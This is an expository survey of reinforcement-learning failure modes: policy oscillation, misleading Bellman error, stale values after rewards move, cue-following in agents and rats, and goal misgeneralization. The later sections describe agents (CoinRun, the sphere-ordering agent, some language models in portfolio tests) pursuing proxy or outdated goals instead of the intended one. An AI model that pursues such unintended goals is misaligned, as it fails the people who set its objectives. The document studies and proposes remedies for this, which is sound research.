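Weighting all states equally is harder in a large problem, where an agent gets most of its data from the states it visits. Koller and Parr's method avoids listing every state, but it needs a model of the problem in which each variable depends on only a few others. Equal weights also don't guarantee good estimates, and the standard iterative method for computing the fit may not converge with them. Koller and Parr solve the equations directly instead.

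*Physics-Informed Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a pendulum task. The controller pushes at full force, in a direction that depends on whether the estimated value rises or falls with the pendulum's speed. The first policy update closed 57% of the gap between no control and a near-optimal controller, but later updates undid the gain and the policy began to alternate. The sign of the estimated slope matched a reference solution 78% of the time after the first update, but only 49% later. The paper's "anchored" variant closed the whole gap and swung the pendulum up.

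*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) explains reversals by dividing the possible weight settings into regions, where all settings in a region produce the same greedy policy. The policy oscillates if evaluating one region's policy gives weights in a second region, and evaluating the second region's policy gives weights back in the first. Sometimes the weights settle on a boundary between regions while the policy keeps switching, which researchers call *chattering*.

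If every evaluation is accurate to within δ, the policies in a cycle eventually come within 2γδ/(1 − γ)² of the best possible return. If the policy stops changing, the bound is 2γδ/(1 − γ), which is 100 times tighter for γ = 0.99. Bertsekas warns that the policies in a cycle need not be good, and that there is often no way to check how far they are from the best one.

One remedy is to group similar states and solve the smaller problem that results. This guarantees that the policy settles, but it ignores differences between states in the same group.

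### Settling on the worst policy

An agent that stops switching policies may have settled on a bad one. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation*, demonstrate this with an example that has only one decision. From state A, the agent goes left through B and D or right through C and E. The left path always earns a total of 0, and the right path earns 2. But the agent uses one value estimate for both B and E, and another for both C and D.

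Two versions of the problem differ only in when the rewards arrive. In both, the true values of B, C and E are 0, 2 and 3. The value of D is 1 in one version and −1 in the other.

| Value of D | Policy evaluated | Estimate for B and E | Estimate for C and D | Next choice at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 3 | 2 | Left |
| 1 | Left | 0 | 1 | Right |
| −1 | Right | 3 | 2 | Left |
| −1 | Left | 0 | −1 | Left |

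When the agent goes right, it learns the correct value of 3 for E and applies it to B as well, so left looks better. If D is worth 1, going left makes right look better and the policy oscillates. If D is worth −1, going left makes right look even worse, so the agent stays with the worse policy. All its estimates for the states it visits after A are exact.

This example also shows that grouping states isn't enough to prevent reversals. Bertsekas's method fixes the weight of each state within its group in advance, whereas here the weight depends on which states the current policy visits.

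Young and Sutton found the worst outcome with Q-learning and with two methods that change the policy gradually. In the other version, the gradual methods stopped the oscillation, but only by settling on a random mixture of left and right. A neural network with two hidden units usually settled on the worse policy too, though 7 of 30 runs oscillated. With four hidden units, the network learned the better policy, but slowly.

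Monte Carlo policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly using complete returns, avoid both problems. They can still get stuck at local maxima, and their updates are noisier.

### Why returning to a state may not correct it

An agent that overrates a state tends to go there, but these visits may not soon correct the error. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) explain why in *DisCor*. The agent updates a state's value towards a target that depends on its estimates for later states. If it visits those later states less often, it can update the first state many times towards a target that stays wrong.

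In Kumar and colleagues' example, each episode starts at the root of a branching tree and ends at one of its tips. The root gets the most visits and each tip gets few, although the correct values have to spread back from the tips. A network that shares weights between states can also make correct values wrong again. They prove that for some such trees, the number of training rounds needed grows exponentially with the tree's depth, even if the agent has data on every possible move and the network can represent the correct values almost exactly.

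Their method gives more weight to updates whose targets are probably accurate. On several robot tasks, its final success rate was 50% higher than that of a standard method. But it has to estimate the errors in the targets, since the true values are unknown.

Changing the policy too early can also prevent an agent from collecting the data it needs to correct an error in its value estimates. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes this with PPO, a widely used learning method, in a small world of four connected rooms. The agent overrated rarely visited areas, and its policy there deteriorated. Further updates steered it away from those areas, so it never collected the data that would have corrected the values. When the agent waited for its estimates to settle before each policy change, it reached the best policy, although it had to gather data for longer under each policy.

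When value estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, the weights can grow without limit instead of settling. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how growing weights make the agent greedier, which leads it to exploit errors in the estimates and makes the weights grow further. The paper proves new convergence results for Q-learning with estimates of this form.

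*Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) shows that the weights stay bounded if the agent's choices become less sensitive to the estimates as the weights grow. It also gives a single-weight example in which learning from a fixed policy fails because the update equation has either no solution or an unstable one. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable variant that limits the size of the estimates and uses a separate network for the targets.

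Stable estimates can still produce a bad policy. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (2025) points out that Q-learning may converge to a unique solution that isn't optimal, and cites experiments from 2024 in which Q-learning converged to the worst policy.

### Policy churn

Deep networks also change their greedy policies very quickly, for what seems to be a different reason. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues studied agents learning Atari games in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022). In a typical run, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. Over ten million updates, this adds up to about a million changes per state. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

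Schaul and colleagues attribute this churn to noisy updates in networks where each update can affect every state. They doubt that it is policy oscillation, which occurs when an estimator can't represent the values it needs. Their networks should have had enough capacity, and larger networks churned more. The churn also continued when they trained on fixed data with Monte Carlo targets, but dropped sharply when only a linear part of the network could learn.

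Most of these changes seem harmless. In *Pong*, about 5% of preferred actions still changed with each update after the agent was playing almost perfectly, probably because many policies play equally well. Churn can also help agents explore. Agents often learned well without deliberate random moves, but their performance often collapsed when the researchers also removed most of the churn from their behaviour. Widening the action gap, as Bellemare and colleagues did for the bicycle, reduced churn. A rapidly changing policy is weak evidence of wandering unless the agent's returns or its distance to the goal also fail to improve.

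### Why training error can look fine

During training, researchers often watch the *Bellman error*, the difference between a value estimate and its target. If this error is zero for every state and action, all the values are correct, but on incomplete data it can be zero even when the values are badly wrong.

Suppose an agent in the corridor has moved left from cell 7 to cell 8 but has never made a move from cell 8. If its highest estimate in cell 8 is 5, the target for moving left from cell 7 is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An estimate of 4.5 then gives a Bellman error of zero, although neither true value can exceed 1, so the training error doesn't reveal the false peak at cell 8. The leak in Penedones and colleagues' chain would be almost as hard to detect, because the leaked values satisfy the update equation everywhere except at the wall.

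Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that complete data doesn't make the size of the Bellman error a reliable guide either. If Δ(s) is the error in the value of a state and s′ is the next state, then in a deterministic world

Bellman error = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′).

Similar errors in neighbouring states mostly cancel out. With γ = 0.99, values that are all too high by 100 have a Bellman error of only 1. An average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. (Adding the same amount to every value wouldn't change the agent's choices, but inflating one region could.)

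Fujimoto and colleagues tested three training methods on a single 1,000-step run of a simulated running robot, with no transitions missing.

| Training method | Average Bellman error | Average value error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize the Bellman error directly | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| Fit repeatedly to targets from a fixed copy | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Fit to complete returns | 2.76 | 2.75 |

The method with the lowest Bellman error had the least accurate values. The mismatch was worse when the training data came from a noisier policy than the one being evaluated. With direct minimization on the same robot, the mean squared Bellman error fell from 0.96 on data without noise to 0.09 on the noisiest data, while the value error rose from 3% to 50% of the average true value.

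The definition of the training error matters in a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) compares two definitions. The usual one is the target minus the estimate. The other is the actual change in the estimate after an update, divided by the step size. The two are identical when the agent stores its values in a table, but they differ in neural networks, and they differ more in the larger networks tested.

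The Bellman error is useful for tracking one training method on data from the policy under evaluation, where Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlates strongly with the value error. It is much less useful for choosing between methods or for finding false peaks in places the data doesn't cover. A more direct test is to run the greedy policy and measure its returns and distance to the goal, as long as the starting points include the places where the agent might get stuck.

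## What happens when the reward or the goal moves

Value estimates can also become wrong when the agent has learned perfectly. If the reward moves after the agent has learned the correct values, those values still lead to the old location, and the former goal becomes a false peak. (Animals, too, may keep approaching a cue after its reward has lost its worth.)

Suppose an agent knows the exact values in the corridor, with γ = 0.9, and someone then removes the reward from cell 0. Entering cell 0 still ends the episode but earns nothing. With a step size of 0.1, each visit multiplies the estimate for the move into cell 0 by 0.9. If cell 1 has a side door that the agent rates at 0.3, the agent needs 12 unrewarded visits to cell 0 before it rates the door higher, because the estimate for the old goal is still 0.31 after 11 visits and falls to 0.28 after the 12th.

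Estimates for cells further back take longer to correct, because each is updated from a neighbour's estimate that is also out of date. Suppose the side door is in cell k instead, and an agent that passes it can only walk forwards. After n unrewarded journeys, the estimate for walking on from cell k is its original value times the probability of getting fewer than k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time.

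| Door's distance from the old goal | Original estimate for walking on | Estimate after 12 journeys | Journeys until it falls below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 41 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 49 |

After 12 journeys, the highest of these estimates is in cell 3, so the false peak has moved back along the corridor.

An agent that can turn round may start pacing near the old goal. Suppose there is no side door and the agent uses Q-learning. After three unrewarded visits, it rates entering cell 0 at 0.73 and stepping back from cell 1 to cell 2 at 0.81, so it steps back. But the estimates in cell 2 are still high for going forwards, and they send it to cell 1 again. On its fourth journey, the agent makes this round trip 14 times before it finally enters cell 0. (This assumes that it broke an earlier tie in favour of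 cell 0.)

The agent underrates the new location. A greedy agent keeps visiting places it overrates, which gives it a chance to correct those ratings, but it has no reason to visit a place it underrates. If the reward is now behind the side door, the door's rating stays at 0.3 until the agent goes through it.

### Old experience after a reversal

*Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues, 2022) tested two common learning methods in an endless grid world scattered with green and red items. Green items initially earned 1 and red items −1. Over two million steps, these rewards reversed every 100,000 or every million steps, either abruptly or gradually over the whole interval.

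DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, failed on all four schedules. PPO, which adjusts its policy using only recent experience, adapted well to gradual reversals over a million steps. It had the most trouble with abrupt reversals every 100,000 steps.

DQN learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of past moves. After a reversal, the buffer still contains many moves in which green items earned a reward, so training keeps reinforcing the old values. DQN also made fewer random moves as training went on, which gave it fewer chances to discover the change. When the researchers shrank the buffer and restarted exploration at each reversal, DQN recovered from abrupt reversals that came every million steps. But restarting exploration this way requires knowing when the reward will change, and a buffer that is too small also harms learning.

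Reactive Exploration trains a model to predict the next observation and reward, then gives the agent a bonus where the predictions are wrong, which attracts it to places that have changed. In one test, the colours of the items and background changed every 500,000 steps. PPO failed whenever the new colours were in use, but it adapted quickly when given the bonus. If the bonus is too large, the agent only explores.

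### Letting unvisited values decay

Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, deal with old values more directly. Alongside its normal learning, their agent repeatedly picks states at random from all possible states, whether or not it has visited them recently, and updates their estimates:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)Q(s, a) + ηb.

Here b is a baseline, often 0, and η is the forgetting rate. With b = 0 and η = 0.015, a rate used in several tests, an estimate of 1 in a table falls below 0.3 after 80 such updates, even if the agent makes no unrewarded visits.

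Decay also erases values that are still correct. If the true value changes by at most Δ per step, then after τ steps without a visit, the old estimate may be off by up to its original error plus Δτ. Störck and colleagues derive an error bound that is lowest with complete forgetting if this sum is greater than the baseline's error, and with no forgetting if it is smaller. An agent usually can't tell which case it is in, so the researchers use a rate in between.

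The method was tested in six changing tasks, with ten runs each. In one, the agent had to pick up the correct one of two boxes, and the correct box switched three times in two million steps with no visible sign. Two others were versions of a moon-landing game in which the target pad switched about eight times in a million steps. The remaining three changed the physics gradually. The table shows the average return over all of training, and higher is better. The standard method was DQN or a related method for continuous actions.

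| Task | Standard method | With decay | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a box | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Moon landing, discrete controls | −280.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 |
| Moon landing, continuous controls | −25.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Balancing a pole with weakening force | 98.9 | 394.3 | 475.5 |
| Driving uphill with a weakening engine | −187.3 | −177.3 | −147.8 |
| Balancing a pendulum on a cart of falling mass | 945.0 | 984.1 | 860.1 |

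Decay improved on the standard method in every task and had the best average rank of the methods tested, though its narrow lead over PPO was not statistically significant. It also helped in five of the six tasks when nothing changed, so clearing out old values is probably not the only reason for the improvement.

Another reason may be that decay limits overestimation. In the driving task every step gives a reward of −1, so no true value is positive. DQN nevertheless gave states near the goal very high positive values, and even with Double DQN the estimates reached about 6,000. With decay they stayed at a few tens, which is still too high. The car then reached the goal in nearly all the sample drives.

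The method needs a way to generate valid states. For the box task, the researchers could use all 2,016 possible arrangements, but that would be much harder for a robot that sees the world through a camera.

### Replanning with a model

An agent with a map of the corridor and a separate record of where rewards are can correct its values much faster. After one unrewarded visit to cell 0, it can set the recorded reward there to 0 and recalculate every value, instead of making as many as 48 more journeys. It still has to find the new reward, and its record must be able to change quickly.

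In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) compared several agents on a frozen lake of nine squares, where a goal and a hole swapped places five times in 500 episodes. After the first swap, Q-learning and a Bayesian agent with a learned reward model both needed about 40 episodes to recover. An active inference planner, which chose actions that should lead to preferred outcomes and reduce its uncertainty, treated the swap as a change of context and recovered in one episode. Average scores out of 100 were 66 for Q-learning, 64 for the Bayesian agent and 99 for the planner.

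The Bayesian agent adapted slowly because it kept counting all its past evidence. If such an agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then finds a reward in the same place 100 times, it needs 100 unrewarded visits to lower its estimated chance of a reward there to one half. A Q-learner with a step size of 0.1 needs only seven unrewarded visits to halve an estimate, however long it has been learning. In the experiment, the Bayesian agent took longer to recover after each swap.

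But the comparison favoured the planner, because its designers had built in the knowledge that the goal was always in one of two places. When the planner found the hole in one place, it could infer that the goal was in the other. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian learner with more explicit beliefs about the context might do as well.

A model can also go out of date in places the agent no longer visits. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) tested two agents with learned models in a maze containing lava. In one test, the lava became safe to cross, which opened a shortcut that an agent could find only by leaving its usual route. WorldCloner, which learns explicit rules, adapted faster than PPO, but Dreamer, which learns a neural network model, never found the shortcut. In another test, safe lava became harmful,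 which an agent could discover on its usual route, and both agents adapted fully and faster than PPO.

### Changing goals too often or too rarely

When an agent chooses its own goals, changing estimates can make it switch goals before it reaches any of them. Suppose an agent starts in cell 5 of the corridor, with a goal at each end. If it commits to either goal, it arrives in 5 steps. If its estimates are so noisy that it picks a goal at random before every step, it takes a random walk and needs 25 steps on average. With each goal 50 steps away, the random walk takes 2,500 steps on average, compared with 50 for an agent that commits.

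An agent that never reconsiders avoids this problem, but it may spend a whole episode pursuing a goal it can't reach. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for agents that explore by setting themselves goals. The agent scores each candidate goal by dividing its estimated value, which is higher for goals the agent can reach sooner, by the number of times the agent has been there. It keeps the chosen goal until it reaches it or the goal's estimated value falls below what it was when the agent chose it.

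With γ = 0.9, a goal five steps away has a value of about 0.59. If the agent's first step takes it further away, the value falls to 0.53 and the agent drops the goal. If it first takes three steps towards the goal, the value rises to 0.81. One step back lowers the value only to 0.73, which is still above 0.59, so the agent keeps the goal. If the values are exact and every move has a predictable result, the value rises at every step and the agent never drops a goal before reaching it.

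Yang and colleagues compared this rule with choosing a goal at every step or only once per episode, in 13 simulated environments with 20 runs each. In one environment, agents could accidentally enter a room they couldn't leave, and those that chose once per episode kept pursuing goals they could no longer reach.

| Method | Average share of the space explored during training |
|---|---|
| Drop a goal when its value falls | 86.0% |
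| Choose again at every step | 83.5% |
| Choose once per episode | 82.5% |
| Random actions | 40.2% |

Yang and colleagues warn that choosing a new goal at every step can make an agent act almost at random. But their agents that did this explored far more on average than agents taking random actions, and only slightly less than agents using the new rule. How the agents scored possible goals mattered more than when they reconsidered them. All three versions explored more than two earlier methods that scored goals differently, which explored 78.7% and 74.2% on average.

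The rule can also leave an agent stuck, because it checks whether the value has fallen rather than whether the agent is making progress. An agent that gets closer to its goal and then starts wandering around a false peak may still have a value above the original one. It won't drop the goal unless further learning lowers the estimate.

### Language models that have to change goals

Researchers have also tested whether language models change goals when they should. These experiments measure behaviour, so they do not show that a model contains a stale value estimate. A model that sticks to an old goal may instead be continuing a pattern in its earlier messages or misreading its instructions. Most of the models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

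In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. They told the models to minimize emissions for the first 16 or 32 steps, then maximize profit for 10 more. The models had to notice for themselves when to switch. In the 32-step version, the newer models consistently recognised the new goal, unlike the older GPT-4o-mini. Most then followed it fairly closely, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

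Switching goals was harder for models that inherited a bad record. In another test, GPT-4o-mini traded through the emissions phase and for 10 steps after it, then a newer model took over for the next 10. When the emissions phase lasted 16 steps, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently adjusted the whole portfolio to the new goal, and when it lasted 32, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the old holdings.

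Menon and colleagues also changed the instructions without announcing it. After 15 steps of maximizing profit, the models were supposed to minimize emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better when it reasoned before acting. Unclear wording can contribute to such failures. In a related test, GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the instructions explicitly told it to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held.

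These tests had no human comparison, but *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared when people and models abandon a goal. Players filled nets with one kind of sea animal at a time. Offers changed from turn to turn, and switching to another animal meant losing the current catch. The *indifference point* is how much better switching had to be before a player was equally likely to switch or stay. The best possible player has an indifference point of 0, and a positive number means staying too long.

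| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate human choices, switched goals too readily and filled about half as many nets as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, abandoned a goal just once in each of 10 games and never in the other 30, which was too few times to calculate an indifference point. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to the human averages, but the human data was public, so the model may have seen it in training.

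Persistence alone doesn't explain these scores. Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched.

In Molinaro and colleagues' main experiment, players chose one of six potions to make on each turn and had to discover the recipes. People repeated their previous choice of potion 54% of the time, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both did so 93% of the time. GPT-5 had usually found a recipe that worked, and it made the potion correctly on 87% of turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 7%, so it mostly kept choosing a goal it was failing to reach. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the same rules, its success rate rose to 45%, although it repeated its goals even more often.

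## Cues that attract the agent after they stop leading anywhere

When a reward moves, an agent may keep returning to the old location. It can fail in a similar way if the reward stays put but a familiar sign of it moves.

Suppose again that a lamp hangs over cell 1 of the corridor throughout training, but this time the agent can see its own position as well as the lamp. It estimates a cell's value by adding two learned numbers, one for the cell and one for the lamp if the lamp is overhead. After each move, temporal-difference learning adjusts every number that contributed to the estimate by the same amount. The numbers for cell 1 and the lamp both start at 0 and always change together, so each is 0.5 when they add up to the true value of 1. The other cells have no lamp, so each cell's own number accounts for its full value.

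All the estimates are now exact. Then somebody moves the lamp to cell 8, after the agent has stopped learning.

| | Cell 9 | Cell 8 | Cell 7 | Cell 6 | Cell 3 | Cell 2 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Estimate | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Moving the lamp has created a false peak in the value estimates at cell 8 and a false dip at cell 1. A greedy agent that starts at the left-hand wall walks to the lamp in cell 8 and continues to cell 7. The cell behind it now has an estimated value of 0.98 and the cell ahead only 0.59, so it turns back and paces between cells 7 and 8 forever. An agent that starts in cell 5 heads the right way but gets only as far as cell 2. Cell 1 has lost the half of its value that came from the lamp and now looks worse than cell 3, so this agent paces between cells 2 and 3.

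### Rats that approach the signal

Experiments with rats have tested whether a cue still attracts them after its reward loses value. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola, 2015) reports an experiment in which 48 rats learned that a lever signalled sugar water. The lever slid out for 8 seconds while a light flashed. It then retracted, and a drop of sugar water arrived in a nearby tray whatever the rat had done. Some rats spent much of the 8 seconds at the lever, and others went mainly to the tray. Both groups collected the sugar water promptly on almost every trial, so both had learned when it was coming.

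The researchers then made half the rats averse to sugar water. These rats drank it in their home cages and immediately received an injection that made them ill. The other half had the same drink and injection, but on separate days. In the final test the lever appeared as before, but no sugar water followed. The averse rats had never experienced the lever together with a drink they disliked, so trial and error could not yet have lowered the lever's value. They had a reason to change their behaviour only if they used their knowledge that the lever predicted sugar water.

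The averse rats touched the lever more than they had in training. They visited the tray less, although this was only a statistical trend for the group as a whole. When Morrison and colleagues split the rats at the median by how strongly they favoured the lever, nearly all the change came from the half that favoured the tray. In the other half, neither lever contacts nor tray visits changed significantly.

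Temporal-difference learning offers an explanation for why the lever keeps attracting rats. It stores a single number for the cue, which reflects how good past outcomes were but not what they were. Making the sugar water unpleasant away from the lever therefore leaves that number unchanged. A rat that expects sugar water in the tray, and separately knows how much it likes sugar water, can adjust at once, much like an agent that replans with a map and a separate record of rewards.

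The two kinds of rat are less distinct than this suggests. Every rat visited the tray to some extent, and by the stricter standards of some other studies, few would have counted as lever-seekers. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the rats that favoured the lever kept visiting the tray because the tray itself may have become a cue for them. *When cues take the wheel* (Bode, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on cues and addiction, describes a continuum and notes that an animal may approach one cue but respond to another by going straight to the reward. The evidence in humans is mostly indirect, such as measurements of how strongly a cue draws a person's gaze.

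### Agents that ignore the coin

Similar errors occur in agents that play video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one rewarded in training.

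Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Their original agent did almost as well when the coin was invisible, so it probably ran into the coins it collected by accident.

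The CoinRun agent has a *critic*, which estimates values, and an *actor*, which chooses actions and learns using those estimates. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels. The critic had learned to associate value with the end of a level. Its estimates were much higher there than elsewhere, and whether or not a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

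But the actor had apparently learned to move right. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An agent that greedily followed this critic would have stayed at the wall, so a faulty value estimate does not fully explain what the agent did.

In another game, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but only the chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so finding keys was the difficult part. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

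A cue can also be another player. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it could learn by following an expert partner. They replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following it and collecting penalties, even though it received its past reward as an input. It scored far worse than a player that moved at random.

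### Which features become cues

The lamp and cell 1 shared the credit equally because they always appeared together and the agent learned about both at the same rate. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how trained networks divide credit. They rewarded agents for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents on a second object. Each test maze contained two objects, often in combinations the agent had never seen.

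The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Features that the agent had learned to value in the first stage kept some of their value after the second, even if they were no longer part of the goal.

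Their model of this process resembles the lamp example. An object's value is the sum of numbers for its features, and training adjusts the numbers for the current goal until they reach a target. The table shows a simplified version with a target of 1, in which the agent learns about all features at the same rate.

| Training | Red | Cross | Black | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
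| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the black cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is a cross. Training adds only another 0.5, divided between "cross" and "black", so "black" ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. "Red" keeps its 0.5 because no red objects appear in the second stage. The agent now rates the red cross, which no longer earns anything, above the black cross.

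Brown and Young observed all three effects: old values persisted, shared features gained value, and new features gained less. But a version of their model that ignored training order predicted choices almost as well, so order probably matters less overall than this example suggests. The experiments also used only one type of network and one random seed per agent.

Language models may follow cues they learned in training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on moving through grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of trials. Of its moves that were not on a shortest route, 75% went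 towards the key.

The key was mostly a minor distraction, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of these trials. Another test had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67% of trials. It reached the goal 71% of the time with the key present and 76% without it, a difference that could be chance with about 100 trials of each. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. That is plausible, but the test measured only where the model went, so it can't show whether the model assigns a value to keys.

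### When pursuit becomes wandering

An agent that walks straight to a misplaced lamp is making no progress towards its goal, but it isn't lost. An observer can distinguish this from aimless movement by measuring the agent's distance to both the cue and the goal. If the distance to the cue keeps falling, the agent is competently pursuing the cue. If neither distance falls over a suitable number of steps, the agent is wandering.

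An agent starts to wander when it can get no closer to a cue that still attracts it. The agent under the lamp reaches this point as soon as it arrives, because the lamp stays lit and nothing else happens. A key disappears when the agent collects it, so the agent can go on to the next one. But the game displayed collected keys in a corner of the screen, and Langosco and colleagues' agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them there, leaving chests unopened. An agent following a moving partner, however, can keep pursuing it competently for a whole episode.

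Langosco and colleagues also tested a statistical method for recognising when an agent is pursuing a goal. For each path through a small grid, they calculated its probability for an agent heading to a particular square, averaged over all possible target squares, and compared this with its probability under policies that had no goal. An agent that reliably walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. For an agent that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also wouldn't show when pursuit had ended, because an agent that stays near a lamp looks much like one whose goal is to be there.

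Wandering can be less harmful than competently following the wrong partner. When Shah and colleagues turned their agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. In that game, doing nothing or moving at random usually earned a total of 0 or 1, whereas competently following the wrong partner earned a large negative total.

### Whether further learning corrects the error

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that goal misgeneralization usually corrects itself in an agent that never stops learning. If the agent overrates a plan, it carries out the plan, gets less reward than it expected and lowers its estimate. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he therefore describes goal misgeneralization as a failure to update an agent's desires, meaning roughly its value estimates.

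Suppose the agent in the corridor resumes learning when the lamp moves to cell 8, with a step size of 0.1 for each number. After nine visits to the lamp, the agent values cell 8 less than cell 6 and moves on. But each update has lowered the cell's number as well as the lamp's, so the lamp's has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.30. Moving the lamp to cell 5 would now create a new false peak there.

The dip in estimated value at cell 1 takes longer to correct. The agent keeps turning back at cell 2, so it gets no evidence that cell 1 is better than it looks. Its updates instead lower the correct estimates for the surrounding cells. Cell 1 looks better than cell 3 only after more than a hundred moves, and the agent then reaches the goal.

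The CoinRun and sphere experiments don't test Byrnes's argument, because those agents had stopped training. The agent following the wrong partner could observe its penalties, but they no longer changed its network. In another, more relevant experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent learned continuously, without restarts, and earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that no trees could grow back once all were gone, the agent cut them all down and could never recover. Byrnes makes an exception for mistakes like this, which the agent can't undo.

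Correction can also fail if the cue still leads to a reward occasionally. Suppose a greedy agent chooses between a lamp it rates at 1 and a door it rates at 0.1, although the door is really worth 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the agent would try the door after 22 unrewarded visits to the lamp. But if every fifth visit to the lamp yields a reward of 1, the lamp's estimate never falls below 0.16. The agent will keep choosing the lamp, which is worth 0.2 on average, and never discover that the door is better.

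A similar problem arises in training if the cue nearly always leads to the goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated mouse whose cheese was usually in the corner of a maze. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of the mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. Training that only gets within ε of the best average return can therefore produce such a mouse whenever α ≤ ε.

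Their remedy is to train against *regret*, the best possible return in a maze minus the return the agent earns. An adversary selects the mazes with the highest regret, so a mouse that ignores the cheese will increasingly face mazes where ignoring it means missing a reward. If training reduces the worst-case regret to at most ε, the mouse will fall at most ε short of the best possible return in any maze, however rare that maze was in the original training set.

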